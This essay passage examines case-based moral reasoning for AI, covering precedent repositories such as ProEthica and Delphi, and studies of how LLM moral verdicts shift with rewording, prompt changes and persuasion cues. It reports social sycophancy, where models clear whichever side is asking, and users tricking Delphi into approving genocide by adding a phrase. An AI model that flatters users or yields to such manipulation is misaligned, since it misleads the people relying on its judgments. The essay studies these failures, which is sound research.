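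*Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025), an early description of the project, reported promising first results but gave no figures. Two later evaluations are more informative. The first tested whether the program could find the precedents that the board had cited. *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) reported that the program's structured methods recovered cited precedents in 119 cases at three to eight times the rate of random selection. They also did better than a method that compared whole sections of text.

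In an invented example, a program returns ten of the other 118 cases. A random choice of ten would include any given precedent about 8.5 per cent of the time. Three times that rate is about 25 per cent, and eight times is about 68 per cent. A program at the lower end would be useful to a committee that wanted suggestions, but it would miss most of the precedents the board had considered relevant.

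The comparison with section text supports McLaren's earlier result that structure helps. It may overstate how well both methods perform if the program had access to the passages in which the board discussed the precedents, because a board that relies on an earlier case is likely to adopt some of its language. The citations are also an imperfect standard because the society's database lets people search by subject and keyword, so a board member looking for precedents there will more easily find opinions that use the same words. A program that reproduced these citations could be reproducing the effect of wording on the board.

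The second evaluation, reported in *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026), asked people with engineering training about the five views of a case that ProEthica creates from the extracted components. They judged each view helpful for analysing cases, which matters for a tool meant to assist a committee. But a reader can find a view helpful because it is clear, even if it leaves out a fact that would have changed the verdict. Neither evaluation measured whether two users would approve the same components for the same opinion.

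### Wording and the choice of precedent

A precedent can guide a new verdict only if the system finds it. Feng and colleagues explain how to build a repository in much more detail than how a model would search it. The simplest method is to count the words that two descriptions share. If each word counts once, and small words such as "the" and "his" don't count, a common measure is

> similarity = shared words / √(words in the first text × words in the second text)

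It is 0 if the texts have no words in common and 1 if they use exactly the same ones. Suppose that a repository contains these two invented cases:

> **Holiday case:** An employee falsified an expense claim to pay for a holiday. *Verdict: the manager should report him at once.*
>
> **Wages case:** An employee charged his employer for tools he never bought, to recover unpaid wages. *Verdict: the manager should speak to him first.*

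Ruth could describe her problem to the system in either of two ways, both of which mention the false charge and the debt:

| Ruth's description | Similarity to the holiday case | Similarity to the wages case |
|---|---|---|
| Tom charged his employer for dinners he never bought, to recover an unpaid debt. | 0 | 6/√(9 × 9) ≈ 0.67 |
| Tom falsified an expense claim to get back money the company owed him. | 3/√(9 × 6) ≈ 0.41 | 0 |

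The wages case is the better precedent for both descriptions, because both employees were trying to get money they were owed. But a search with the second description returns the holiday case, and a system that followed that case would recommend that Ruth report Tom at once. Ruth would have broken no rule and left out no important fact, yet the description would have changed the verdict before any person or machine had evaluated the morality of the case.

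Most newer systems use embeddings instead of counting words. A neural network turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Such a system would probably treat "owed" and "unpaid" as related and might well find the wages case both times. But the numbers can also reflect a text's topic and style, which don't always match what matters morally. For example, another game owner might write that her successful company clearly tells its players about data sales, and mention in passing that the advertisers pass their data on to her. The advertisers behave as in the third variant, but much of her wording is closer to the second.

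An overall similarity score wouldn't show which of these had produced the match. Rauch and Weber make the same complaint about ordinary embeddings, so they embed each component separately. A user can then look for cases that share an obligation but involve different actions, and can trace a score to the components that produced it. If the match depends on "falsifies a claim", a user who knows about the debt can object. But she can only object to labels she sees, and if the extraction missed the debt, there will be no component representing it to compare.

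Courts have other ways of dealing with a bad match. Lawyers for each side propose rival precedents and argue about which facts of an earlier case were decisive. Caputo (2026) adds in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that past cases may support several possible rules equally well, so a judge has to choose among them on grounds of justice, policy or principle. The judge then gives reasons that guide later judges in using the decision.

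A complete entry in the repository that Feng and colleagues propose would contain a case and a judgment of which replies are appropriate, but not necessarily the reasons for that judgment. A model that retrieved the game case could learn that people preferred a general answer, but not whether this was because children might be playing or because the question was vague. Later readers of the Quinlan decision disagreed about which of its features were decisive even though they had the court's reasoning. A system that has only ratings can do little other than treat the cases most similar overall to a new one as the morally relevant ones.

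### Delphi and its critics

A system can also learn from described cases without looking them up. The best-known example is Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021. They trained a language model on about 1.7 million moral judgments from crowd workers. Visitors to a website could type in a situation and read Delphi's verdict.

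The situations were very short, often just a phrase. Delphi labeled "killing a bear" as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing one to please your child as wrong. These distinctions are sensible and show that a few added words can convey a morally relevant fact. But the same sensitivity made Delphi easy to mislead. Users found that it would label even genocide as okay if they added that everybody would be happy as a result.

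A phrase as short as "killing a bear" leaves readers to imagine almost all the details before they judge it. Those who condemn the act may be imagining a hunter, while others imagine a bear that has broken into a tent. They may disagree because they pictured different events, but nobody can tell whether they did once a developer has combined their answers into one verdict.

In a response the same year, Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that Delphi turned a description of what some people think into a pronouncement on what is right. A model trained on crowd workers' opinions can at best predict those opinions, but "It's wrong" looks like a moral ruling to a visitor. Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype for studying how well machines can model people's moral judgments, and that nobody should use it for moral advice. They also thought that AI systems need some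 understanding of human norms, because people already use these systems in ways that have moral consequences.

The reply is fair about what the researchers intended, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity from the verdicts. A case repository has an advantage over Delphi here because its users can read the cases. Caputo compares the role of precedent in law with that of training data in AI. A lawyer can read the precedent that a judge relied on and argue that it doesn't apply, but a visitor to Delphi's website could not find out which of the 1.7 million judgments had led to an answer, or object to how they were worded. The objection by Talat and colleagues still applies to a repository if its users treat the average rating from a group of crowd workers as the correct answer.

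### Case-based alignment in 2026

Case-based alignment is much less developed than guiding models with written principles. Caputo treats it as a counterpart to Constitutional AI, but he wrote most of his essay in 2024, so it covers little of later practice. Feng and colleagues planned to extend their work from law to medicine and mental health, and to involve experts from outside Western legal systems. ProEthica is further along, with a working implementation and two evaluations. So far it covers only engineering, with medicine and law next, and Rauch designed it to help professionals make decisions, not to govern a chatbot's replies to the public.

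Researchers are also still working on how a language model should use stored cases. McConomy et al. (2026), in a paper for an August workshop on memory-based reasoning, describe a system that checks a case against a list of conditions, marks each one as present, partly present or absent, and quotes the evidence. A user could then see that a match depended on the word "clearly" and ask whether the company's terms of service were clear. To answer, she would need to read the terms, which the case description doesn't include.

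## How language models judge the same case told differently

A model that uses a case repository receives the new case and the retrieved precedent as text. Another writer might have described either one differently, so it matters how much the verdict depends on the description. Researchers can test this more cleanly on a model than on a person, because a model can judge each version in a fresh session, with no record of the other.

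The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of cases whose verdict changes when the description or the instructions change. If dᵢ is the original text of case i and dᵢ′ is the changed text, then for N cases

> flip rate = (number of cases in which V(dᵢ′) ≠ V(dᵢ)) / N

Some verdicts would change even if the text didn't, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. The noise floor is how often a model disagrees with itself when it gets the identical text again. It can be very high. For *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. It answered yes 41.5 per cent of the time and no 30.7 per cent, avoided a clear answer 26.1 per cent of the time, and refused in the remaining 1.7 per cent. The chance that two of these replies fall into different categories is

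> 1 − (0.415² + 0.307² + 0.261² + 0.017²) ≈ 0.67

So a researcher who asked once with each of two wordings would see a different answer about two times in three, even if the wording had no effect. On the footbridge case, GPT-4o answered no 89 per cent of the time, so two answers would differ 20 per cent of the time. For o1-mini, which almost always said yes in the lever case, they would differ less than 2 per cent of the time. A flip rate therefore means little without the noise floor for the same model and the same kind of case.

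### Rewriting 2,939 disputes

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, March 2026) tested models on everyday disputes, using 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members can blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information, and the models had the same five options.

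Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven variants of each post. Three were surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. Two changed the point of view. The other six added a persuasion cue, a sentence meant to move blame towards or away from the narrator.

Four models judged the variants, giving 129,156 judgments in all. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted a flip when a model's verdict on a variant differed from the verdict it had given most often in three runs on the original. These are the flip rates:

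| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

The researchers concluded that surface edits changed verdicts no more than chance would, while changing the point of view had a real effect. Across all the variants, 58 per cent of the changed verdicts switched between blaming and clearing the narrator, the person asking for judgement. The rest changed only who shared the blame or the innocence.

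The comparison with the noise floor is not quite fair, though. The noise floor is the share of posts on which three runs of the original text did not all agree, whereas a flip is a single new answer that differs from the majority of those three. When three runs split two to one, only one answer differs from the majority, so an average noise floor of 8.3 per cent means that fewer than 3 per cent of individual answers differed from it. A fourth run on the same text would differ from the majority somewhat more often than that, but less often than 8.3 per cent.

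The table shows signs of this mismatch. DeepSeek and Qwen have lower flip rates after surface edits than their noise floors, which would mean that changing the text made their verdicts more stable. GPT-4.1's rate after surface edits is nearly twice its noise floor, even on the published figures, so surface edits probably did change some verdicts. A few of the edits may also have been less trivial than intended. One removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a discussion of body image, where those details could well matter.

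### Which cases flip

To find out which posts were most fragile, the researchers gave 200 of them to each model fifteen times and measured how much the verdicts varied. If pₖ is the share of runs that ended in verdict k, their measure is

> normalised entropy = −(Σ pₖ ln pₖ) / ln 5

A post's uncertainty score is 0 if the model always gives it the same verdict and 1 if the model gives all five verdicts equally often. A post that gets one verdict twelve times and another three times scores 0.31. Verdicts on posts with higher scores flipped more often after a rewrite. The estimated chance of a flip was 15 to 25 per cent at a score of 0.05 and 35 to 55 per cent at 0.4, depending on the model. This suggests that rewrites mostly change verdicts that were already uncertain.

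Cases in which a model had originally blamed no one were the most fragile, but the paper gives two flip rates for them, 30.2 and 54.0 per cent. The higher figure appears with rates of 50.6 per cent for cases in which everyone was to blame, 29.8 per cent for those that blamed the narrator, and 8.9 per cent for those that blamed the other party. This set can't be right for the experiment as a whole. The other party was to blame in 55.6 per cent of the original verdicts. Even if all the remaining verdicts had flipped at the lowest of the other three rates, the overall rate would be

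> 0.556 × 8.9 + 0.444 × 29.8 ≈ 18.2 per cent

but the paper reports 12.4 per cent. A rate of 30.2 per cent for the no-fault cases is compatible with that total. The higher set may come from a different sample or a different way of counting, which the paper doesn't explain. It is safest to rely only on the ranking, which makes sense, since a case in which nobody clearly did wrong is close to several other verdicts.

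### Whether the point of view changed the verdicts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results give reasons to doubt that narrative perspective had much effect on the verdicts, although they think the models treat it as a clue to the social situation. The original posts were already in the first person, and one of the two point-of-view rewrites kept "I" throughout. That rewrite removed the references to Reddit and its slang, ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?", and flipped 21.3 per cent of verdicts. The third-person rewrite, which called the narrator "the main person", flipped 27.3 per cent, so most of the effect appeared without changing to the third person.

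The instructions changed as well. One passage in the paper says that the models judged every version under identical instructions, but the prompts in the appendix differ:

| | Original post | First-person rewrite | Third-person rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the prompt calls the text | a post from the forum | an ethical dilemma | an ethical dilemma |
| Label that blames the narrator | YTA ("You're the Asshole") | At_Fault or InTheWrong | Main_At_Fault |
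| Label that clears the narrator | NTA ("Not the Asshole") | Not_At_Fault or NotInTheWrong | Others_At_Fault |

Labels can affect the answer. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Here the labels also differ in meaning. "Not the Asshole" refers only to the narrator, although its definition adds that the other party is to blame. "Others_At_Fault" explicitly means that someone else is to blame, so it doesn't fit a verdict that clears the narrator without blaming anyone. After the rewrites, the models blamed one party alone less often and chose "everyone" or "no one" more often. The new labels could explain part of that shift.

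The rewrites may have changed the facts too. Gemini was told to write the third-person version in "clear and neutral language", which would remove loaded words along with the "I". In one published example, a narrator writes that an ex "gave me his old gaming chair". In the third-person version, a partner gives the main person "an old gaming chair". The rewrite omits whose chair it was, which could matter in a dispute about who should keep it. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all preserved the core conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

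To separate these causes, someone would have to judge the original posts with the new labels and the rewritten posts with the old ones. Until then, we know that the changes together flipped about a quarter of the verdicts, but not how much the narrator's perspective contributed. The same caution applies to the finding that 37.9 per cent of the disputes kept their verdicts after surface edits but not after a change of point of view.

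The paper also claims that models sound more confident about third-person stories. Confidence here is the number of words such as "clearly" minus the number of words such as "perhaps". It was higher for third-person stories, but only by 0.082 per 100 words, or about one extra confident word in every 1,200. Each explanation was a single paragraph, so a user would hardly notice the difference.

### Defending yourself to a model

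The persuasion cues flipped these shares of verdicts:

| Added sentence | Intended effect | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator admits having acted this way before | blame the narrator | 12.1% |
| Other people think the narrator was wrong | blame the narrator | 11.6% |
| The narrator feels guilty | blame the narrator | 10.5% |
| The narrator denies doing anything wrong | clear the narrator | 11.0% |
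| The other party has acted this way before | clear the narrator | 10.6% |
| Other people think the narrator was right | clear the narrator | 9.1% |

Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the overall totals. Adding that other people disapproved flipped 11.6 per cent of verdicts but raised the share that blamed the narrator alone by only 4.3 percentage points. Most framing experiments on people detect only this net change, so comparing a 24.3 per cent flip rate in models with a 10-point framing effect in people doesn't show that models are more than twice as easily swayed.

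When the narrator denied having done anything wrong, the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone rose by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man has seen his girlfriend suffer severe anxiety after drinking caffeine, and he tries to change her mind when she asks him for a cup of Earl Grey. Three of the four models originally blamed no one. Gemini then replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong to question her decision with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." After that change, three of the four models blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic" in its explanation.

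Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. That may be so, but the edit also removed statements that conflicted with the new sentence, as Gemini had been instructed to do. In another post, Gemini deleted "I felt bad for blowing up", and a fair judge might think less of a narrator who feels no remorse. Similarly, "They've done this kind of thing before" is an allegation about the other party's past. If Ruth's account said that Tom had padded earlier claims, description invariance would not require the same verdict. The persuasion results therefore mix the influence of rhetoric with reasonable responses to new evidence.

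### The same story under different instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the stories the same and changed the instructions. The models had originally given a verdict and then explained it. In one alternative they explained first. In another, the instructions moved to the system prompt, a message in which developers set general rules for a model, separately from what the user writes. In the last, the models received only the story, with no request for a verdict. The results for 100 unaltered posts were:

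| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

All three averages are well above the 12.4 per cent for changed stories. The researchers conclude that instructions matter more than anything else they tested, but this is a little too strong, because explaining first and moving the instructions each flipped slightly fewer verdicts than the point-of-view rewrites did.

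The samples also differ. For the tests of instructions, the researchers chose equal numbers of cases from four verdict categories, which overrepresented cases whose verdicts change easily. Across the four sets of instructions, at least one verdict differed in 40.5 per cent of the cases where the original verdict blamed the other party, and in about 80 per cent of the rest. The overall rate was about 71 per cent in this balanced sample, and would be about 58 per cent with the full collection's mix of verdicts. The effect would still be large, but the comparison with changed stories exaggerates it.

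The 55 per cent for no instructions is also less reliable because the models replied in ordinary prose, which GPT-4.1-mini then sorted into the five categories. On 59 replies that two people also sorted, it agreed with one person on 47.5 per cent and with the other on 55.9 per cent, while the two people agreed with each other on 67.8 per cent. Some of the flips must therefore be sorting errors. Agreement was much better on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, and the change there was large. With the original instructions, 38.2 per cent of verdicts blamed the narrator alone, compared with 9.2 per cent without instructions. Someone who pastes an account of a quarrel into a chatbot may get a much kinder answer than the same model's benchmark results would suggest.

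GPT-4.1 was the most repeatable model, giving the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1 per cent of the original posts. Yet 39 per cent of its verdicts changed when the instructions moved to the system prompt, compared with 11 per cent of Claude's. These two figures are rough because they rest on 100 posts, and the appendix shows that the researchers also shortened the label definitions when they moved them. Even so, a curator who got the same verdict from GPT-4.1 three times could easily mistake that repeatability for evidence that the verdict would hold under a different prompt.

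Longer reasoning made the models' verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7's verdicts agreed across three sets of instructions in 67.8 per cent of cases, and in 69.2 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning at length first. For DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning version, R1, the figures were 58.6 and 61.3 per cent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

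### New facts and vivid details

Some differences between stories ought to change a model's verdict. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on such differences. They started with 302 dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule, such as by killing a gang leader to save hostages. Some variants spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule ("to prevent greater loss of life"). Others described the victims' suffering vividly ("terrified screams") or replaced strangers with relatives ("your family").

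Sauter and Schirmer asked for each choice 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the answers, so that these would not distort the result. They then measured the shift

> shift = P(break the rule | variant) − P(break the rule | original)

For most models, each kind of variant raised the probability of breaking the rule by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that usually followed the rule shifted about as much as those that usually broke it.

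Some of these shifts are reasonable. Many people think they owe more to their family than to strangers, so the family variant adds a relevant fact. Mentioning the screams is closer to pure framing, since anyone could assume that hostages are frightened. A careful reader could often have worked out the benefit without being told, so stating it resembles the fuller trolley text that Kusev and colleagues gave people.

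The researchers also asked 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People shifted most when the victims were relatives (12.2 points), then when the suffering was vivid (10.5), and least when the text spelled out the benefit (8.3). But the stated benefit had the largest effect on most models. The differences between the three effects in people are small and come from few dilemmas, so their order could change in a larger survey.

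A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not predict whether it would respond to the variants as they did. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with the survey on only 35 per cent of the originals, but its shifts after vivid descriptions correlated with people's at 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 50 per cent, but its shifts on the same variants correlated with people's at only 0.20. Someone who tests a model on one version of each case therefore can't tell whether it will respond to a different telling as people would.

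### A preference for "no"

Reversing the yes-or-no question at the end of a case can change what a model recommends. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a rule conflicted with a better overall outcome, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they recommended inaction more often.

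The preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* reports that in a second experiment, with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whichever action that implied, while people did not. 404 Media illustrated this bias with a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might give opposite recommendations by answering "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call and not help.

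Asking both questions separates the two biases. Suppose that a model says yes to leaving the call 30 per cent of the time, and no to staying on it 60 per cent of the time. (These figures are invented.) Both answers amount to helping, so

> preference for helping = (0.30 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.45
>
> effect of the question = 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30

A curator would record that the model usually refuses to help if they asked only whether to leave, and that it usually helps if they asked only whether to stay. Similarly, a model with this bias could say both that Ruth was not right to report Tom and that she would not have been right to keep quiet.

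The same biases appeared in more naturalistic dilemmas, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Cheung and colleagues identified fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, as the likely source. If they are right, the bias comes from the developer and would remain even if a curator described the case fairly. It is less clear whether the bias toward "no" comes from the word itself or from its usual position as the second option. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) treats word and position as separate parts of the bias.

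### Agreeing with both sides

People in a dispute usually tell different versions of the story. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied how readily models accept the version of the person asking. They define social sycophancy as protecting a user's self-image too much, for instance by approving of bad behaviour or accepting a misleading premise. In their first tests, eight models cleared the narrator in an average of 42 per cent of the forum disputes where the community had blamed them. When people asked for general advice, the models accepted the user's framing in 90 per cent of replies, compared with 60 per cent of human replies.

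One narrator left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch in a park that had no bins, and gave the missing bins as an excuse. GPT-4o accepted the excuse, calling the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. The forum answered that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home.

In a later version of the work, Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models and also rewrote disputes from the other party's point of view. In 48 per cent of the conflicts, the models told whichever side was asking that it was not in the wrong. In the expense case, this would mean telling Ruth that she was right to report Tom and Tom that he did nothing wrong.

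But some of that 48 per cent may be defensible. If the only possible labels are "wrong" and "not wrong", a model that finds no one at fault has to clear both sides. The two sides may also present different facts, as Ruth and Tom did. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a student project, found that rewriting had removed important details from 52 per cent of the reversed posts. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, although it remained substantial. In the same project, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 sided with both narrators in 49 per cent of cases, compared with 66 per cent for V3. So deliberation may help more with one-sided stories than it did with changed instructions, but this is a single comparison.

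Cheng and colleagues' other measures also need care, because at least one of them can count kindness as flattery. *FIGS* (2026) applied three of their automatic scorers to replies from the much newer GPT-5.6-Luna. When two replies were equally warm but reached opposite conclusions, the scorer for emotional validation flagged both. A kind reply that tells someone they behaved badly is not flattery, so having a model judge both sides of a dispute is a more direct test than counting sympathetic phrases.

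We can largely reconcile these results with the finding that self-justification backfires if we separate the facts a narrator gives from the narrator's opinion of them. "I don't think I did anything wrong" contains no excusing fact, and it may sound defensive. A narrator who mentions the missing bins, or the £60 that the company owed, gives the model a reason to excuse them. The choice of facts may therefore help a narrator more than claiming innocence. The instructions probably matter too, since the models van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested blamed narrators much less often when they weren't asked for a verdict.

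### A model that ignored sympathy

Models don't always follow the writer's emotional cues. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had used in an experiment on 31 American federal judges. The descriptions varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but did not succeed.

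This is good evidence against the idea that a model just repeats the feelings a text invites. It comes from one case and one model, though, and GPT-4o could rely on the legal rules supplied with the case, which a forum dispute doesn't have. The result is also less comforting for a case repository than for a court, because a model that ignores a sympathetic portrait and follows precedent closely would give more power to whoever described the precedents.

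Other legal tests gave mixed results. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) examined the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to judge people's character more favorably because someone has wronged them. This effect was stronger in the models than in people, though some other biases were weaker, and results varied between models and between runs. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that answers to its legal questions were similar across models, settings and prompt variations, while people disagreed with one another much more. Sensitivity to wording probably depends on how far the question settles what is relevant.

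### Whether a model inherits the writer's choices

A common worry is that an AI system inherits the choices of whoever wrote its cases. This is true of facts the writer left out, but it applies to people too. A person who reads only the manager's side of the expense claim can't take account of Tom's colleague either. People also aren't good at allowing for a missing side, as the students who read one half of a lawsuit showed. A committee that reads the same stored text as a model is affected by the same omission.

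Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models rarely said they needed more information when they had to choose a label, even though "not enough information" was always an option. They gave no verdict on 0.2 per cent of the original posts when they explained their reasoning first, and on 2.0 per cent when the instructions were in the system prompt. When the prompt didn't ask for a verdict, the share rose to 21.0 per cent, but many of those responses gave advice without a judgment rather than asking for more facts. The models' confidence may come partly from being required to choose a label.

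Wording can affect a model differently from a human reader, so it is too simple to say that the model inherits the writer's slant. A sympathetic portrait that swayed judges had no effect on GPT-4o, narrators who defended themselves received less favorable verdicts, and stated benefits influenced most models more than family ties did. A description balanced for human readers may therefore be unbalanced for a model, or the reverse. Developers also influence the verdict through fine-tuning, and whoever writes the instructions influences it through the labels and the question.

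The way models learn gives some reason to expect particular phrases to affect their verdicts. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) explain in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that language models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns of word use in their training data. Writers probably say that parents are "denying the inevitable" mostly when they think treatment should stop, so a model could connect the phrase with that verdict, whatever else the case contains. Stigmatising notes made medical trainees treat a patient's pain less aggressively. A model might have learned a similar association from real notes, but disputes on Reddit can't show whether it has.

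Models differ from people most clearly in how many cases each one judges. Suppose 100 hospitals each ask their own ethicist about Mr. Jones. Given one description, 45 of the ethicists would lock him in, and given another, 55 would, so the wording changes the decision in at least ten hospitals. Now suppose all 100 hospitals consult the same model, which has a 45% probability of locking him in after the first description and 55% after the second, but always gives its more likely verdict. The change in wording then reverses the decision in every hospital. Disagreement among the ethicists would also warn people that the case is hard, whereas 100 identical answers look like a consensus. Using several models might not restore the warning, because models that converge on legal questions could also converge on the verdict that a biased description favours.

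The written facts of a case can limit a whole court simulation in the same way. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier simulation in which language models played the parties in court. It used facts that judges had written up concisely and conclusively after deciding the cases. The simulated defendants had little to argue about, and in many cases they spent several rounds repeating how sorry they were.

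## Ways to limit the influence of a description

The simulated defendants had little to argue about because they knew only the judges' version of events. A statement that a real defendant made before the verdict might have given them something to dispute. Curators of a case repository can do the same for readers by storing the other party's account.

### An account from each party

Collecting an account from each party prevents one writer from choosing all the facts, the starting point and the narrator. The curator asks Ruth and Tom each to write an account before reading the other's, and stores both with a list of the facts they dispute. Someone who reads both versions of the expense claim learns all four facts that appeared in only one version. Reading order can also affect verdicts, so half of the readers should get Tom's account first.

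Experience in hospitals suggests that hearing from a second party sometimes brings out new information. *The importance of systematic deliberation and stakeholder presence* (Magelssen, Pedersen and colleagues, 2019) reports evaluations of 64 consultations by Norwegian ethics committees. When patients or relatives had attended, important new information had come out according to 6 of 16 committee responses and 3 of 17 clinicians' responses. Some clinicians also complained that the presentation of the case was incomplete or biased. But relatives attended only 13 of 61 consultations, and patients only 4. In a study of ethics committees for nursing homes, home care and other local services, relatives attended 10 of 54 discussions and patients attended none (Magelssen, Karlsen and Thoresen, 2021, *Establishing Clinical Ethics Committees in Primary Care*).

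When one party is missing from a discussion, another can dominate it. Magelssen, Pedersen and Førde, in *Sources of bias in clinical ethics case deliberation*, describe a committee that discussed a psychiatric patient whom staff had restrained for a long time. The head of the department took part and insisted that the restraints met legal requirements, and the committee discussed little else. Magelssen and colleagues suggest letting patients and relatives submit cases and inviting them to the discussion. Their examples come mainly from their own work with Norwegian committees. In *Biases in Clinical Ethics Consultation* (2013), a blog post about the same research, they take no position on how often such bias occurs.

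None of these studies tested whether a second written account improves the verdict. The lawsuit experiment by Brenner and colleagues comes closer to testing this. Reading both sides made people less confident but did not clearly make them more accurate.

Paired accounts also require both parties to be able and willing to write. An unconscious patient can't, and a landlord whose tenant has complained about him online has no reason to. Ruth may have help from the company's lawyers while Tom has none. Two accounts can also make a settled fact look uncertain, as when Ruth denies the £60 debt but the company's own books show it, so the curator still has to check the facts.

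A language model is not a reliable source for the missing account. In a student project, about half of the forum posts that a model had rewritten from the other side had lost important details. A model given only Ruth's account also couldn't supply the facts about Tom's colleague.

### A fixed template

Some facts are missing from a description because nobody thought to ask about them, and a template prompts the writer to look. The four-topic method, which Jonsen developed with Mark Siegler and William Winslade, uses his topics as headings for a clinical case: medical indications, patient preferences, quality of life and contextual features. The University of Washington's *Introduction to Clinical Ethics, 4th edition* compares these to the parts of a medical work-up. Doctors are expected to take a family history and do a physical examination for every patient, even though either may turn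 out to be irrelevant.

The method would have improved the paragraph about Mr. Jones. The University of Washington's *Summary of Methodology* defines quality of life "as experienced by the patient", so a writer who followed that definition would have had to find out what Mr. Jones's room was like.

What a template leaves out depends on who wrote it, and may change when it is revised. The questions about context in the Medical University of Innsbruck's *‘4-Box Method’ for Clinical Decision-making* come from the 2002 edition of the method's textbook and cover money, religion and culture, confidentiality, scarce resources, the law, research and conflicts of interest. The 2015 questions, in the University of Washington's *The Four Box Model* (2020), include one about public health and safety. Public health and safety is the main reason for keeping Mr. Jones in his room, and a writer using the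 older questions would have had to fit it in somewhere else.

None of the four topics covers whose account the facts come from or how the staff have treated the patient. A writer can put a quarrel with the nurses under contextual features, but only if they recognise that it matters. Feminist approaches to clinical ethics pay more attention to who has power over whom, and some ethicists have proposed adding questions about racism to the four topics.

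The headings may also favour one moral theory. *The Four Box Model* pairs medical indications with beneficence and non-maleficence (avoiding harm), and patient preferences with respect for autonomy. A writer who fills in those two boxes has already set up the conflict that Chambers found in many ethics cases. Facts about what the patient and his family mean to each other have no obvious place under these headings.

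A curator can find out what a template excludes by first writing the case without it and then moving each sentence under a heading. For workplace cases, the headings might be the rule, the harm, the motive, the alternatives and the employee's treatment of others. Most sentences in the expense claim case fit under these headings, but none covers how the company treated Tom, who had asked for his £60 twice without getting it. If the same kind of sentence is left over in several cases, the template needs another heading.

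The evidence for templates concerns how people feel about the discussion. In the 2019 Norwegian survey, many committees used a six-step method rather than the four-topic one. On a scale from 1 to 5, clinicians gave the meeting 4.93 for being a positive experience when the committee had used a systematic method and 4.64 when it hadn't. For learning how to discuss an ethical problem, the scores were 4.63 and 4.08.

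These differences may not come from the template. Committees used a template more often for decisions about a current patient than for past cases or general questions, and clinicians may value help more when they still have to decide. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether the advice was right. Sixty per cent of the clinicians wanted support for their own decision, and on average that group found the consultation most useful. Only 7 of 52 agreed even "somewhat" that the meeting had changed their opinion.

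Research on the four-topic method was thin for a long time. When the textbook was already in its sixth edition, *The “four quadrants” approach to clinical ethics case analysis* (2008) reported that a literature search had found only one academic paper demonstrating the method. *Evaluating cognitive bias in clinical ethics supports* (2025) reports that little is known about how cognitive biases affect ethics committees. Its literature search returned 572 records, but its overview of reported biases covers only four studies.

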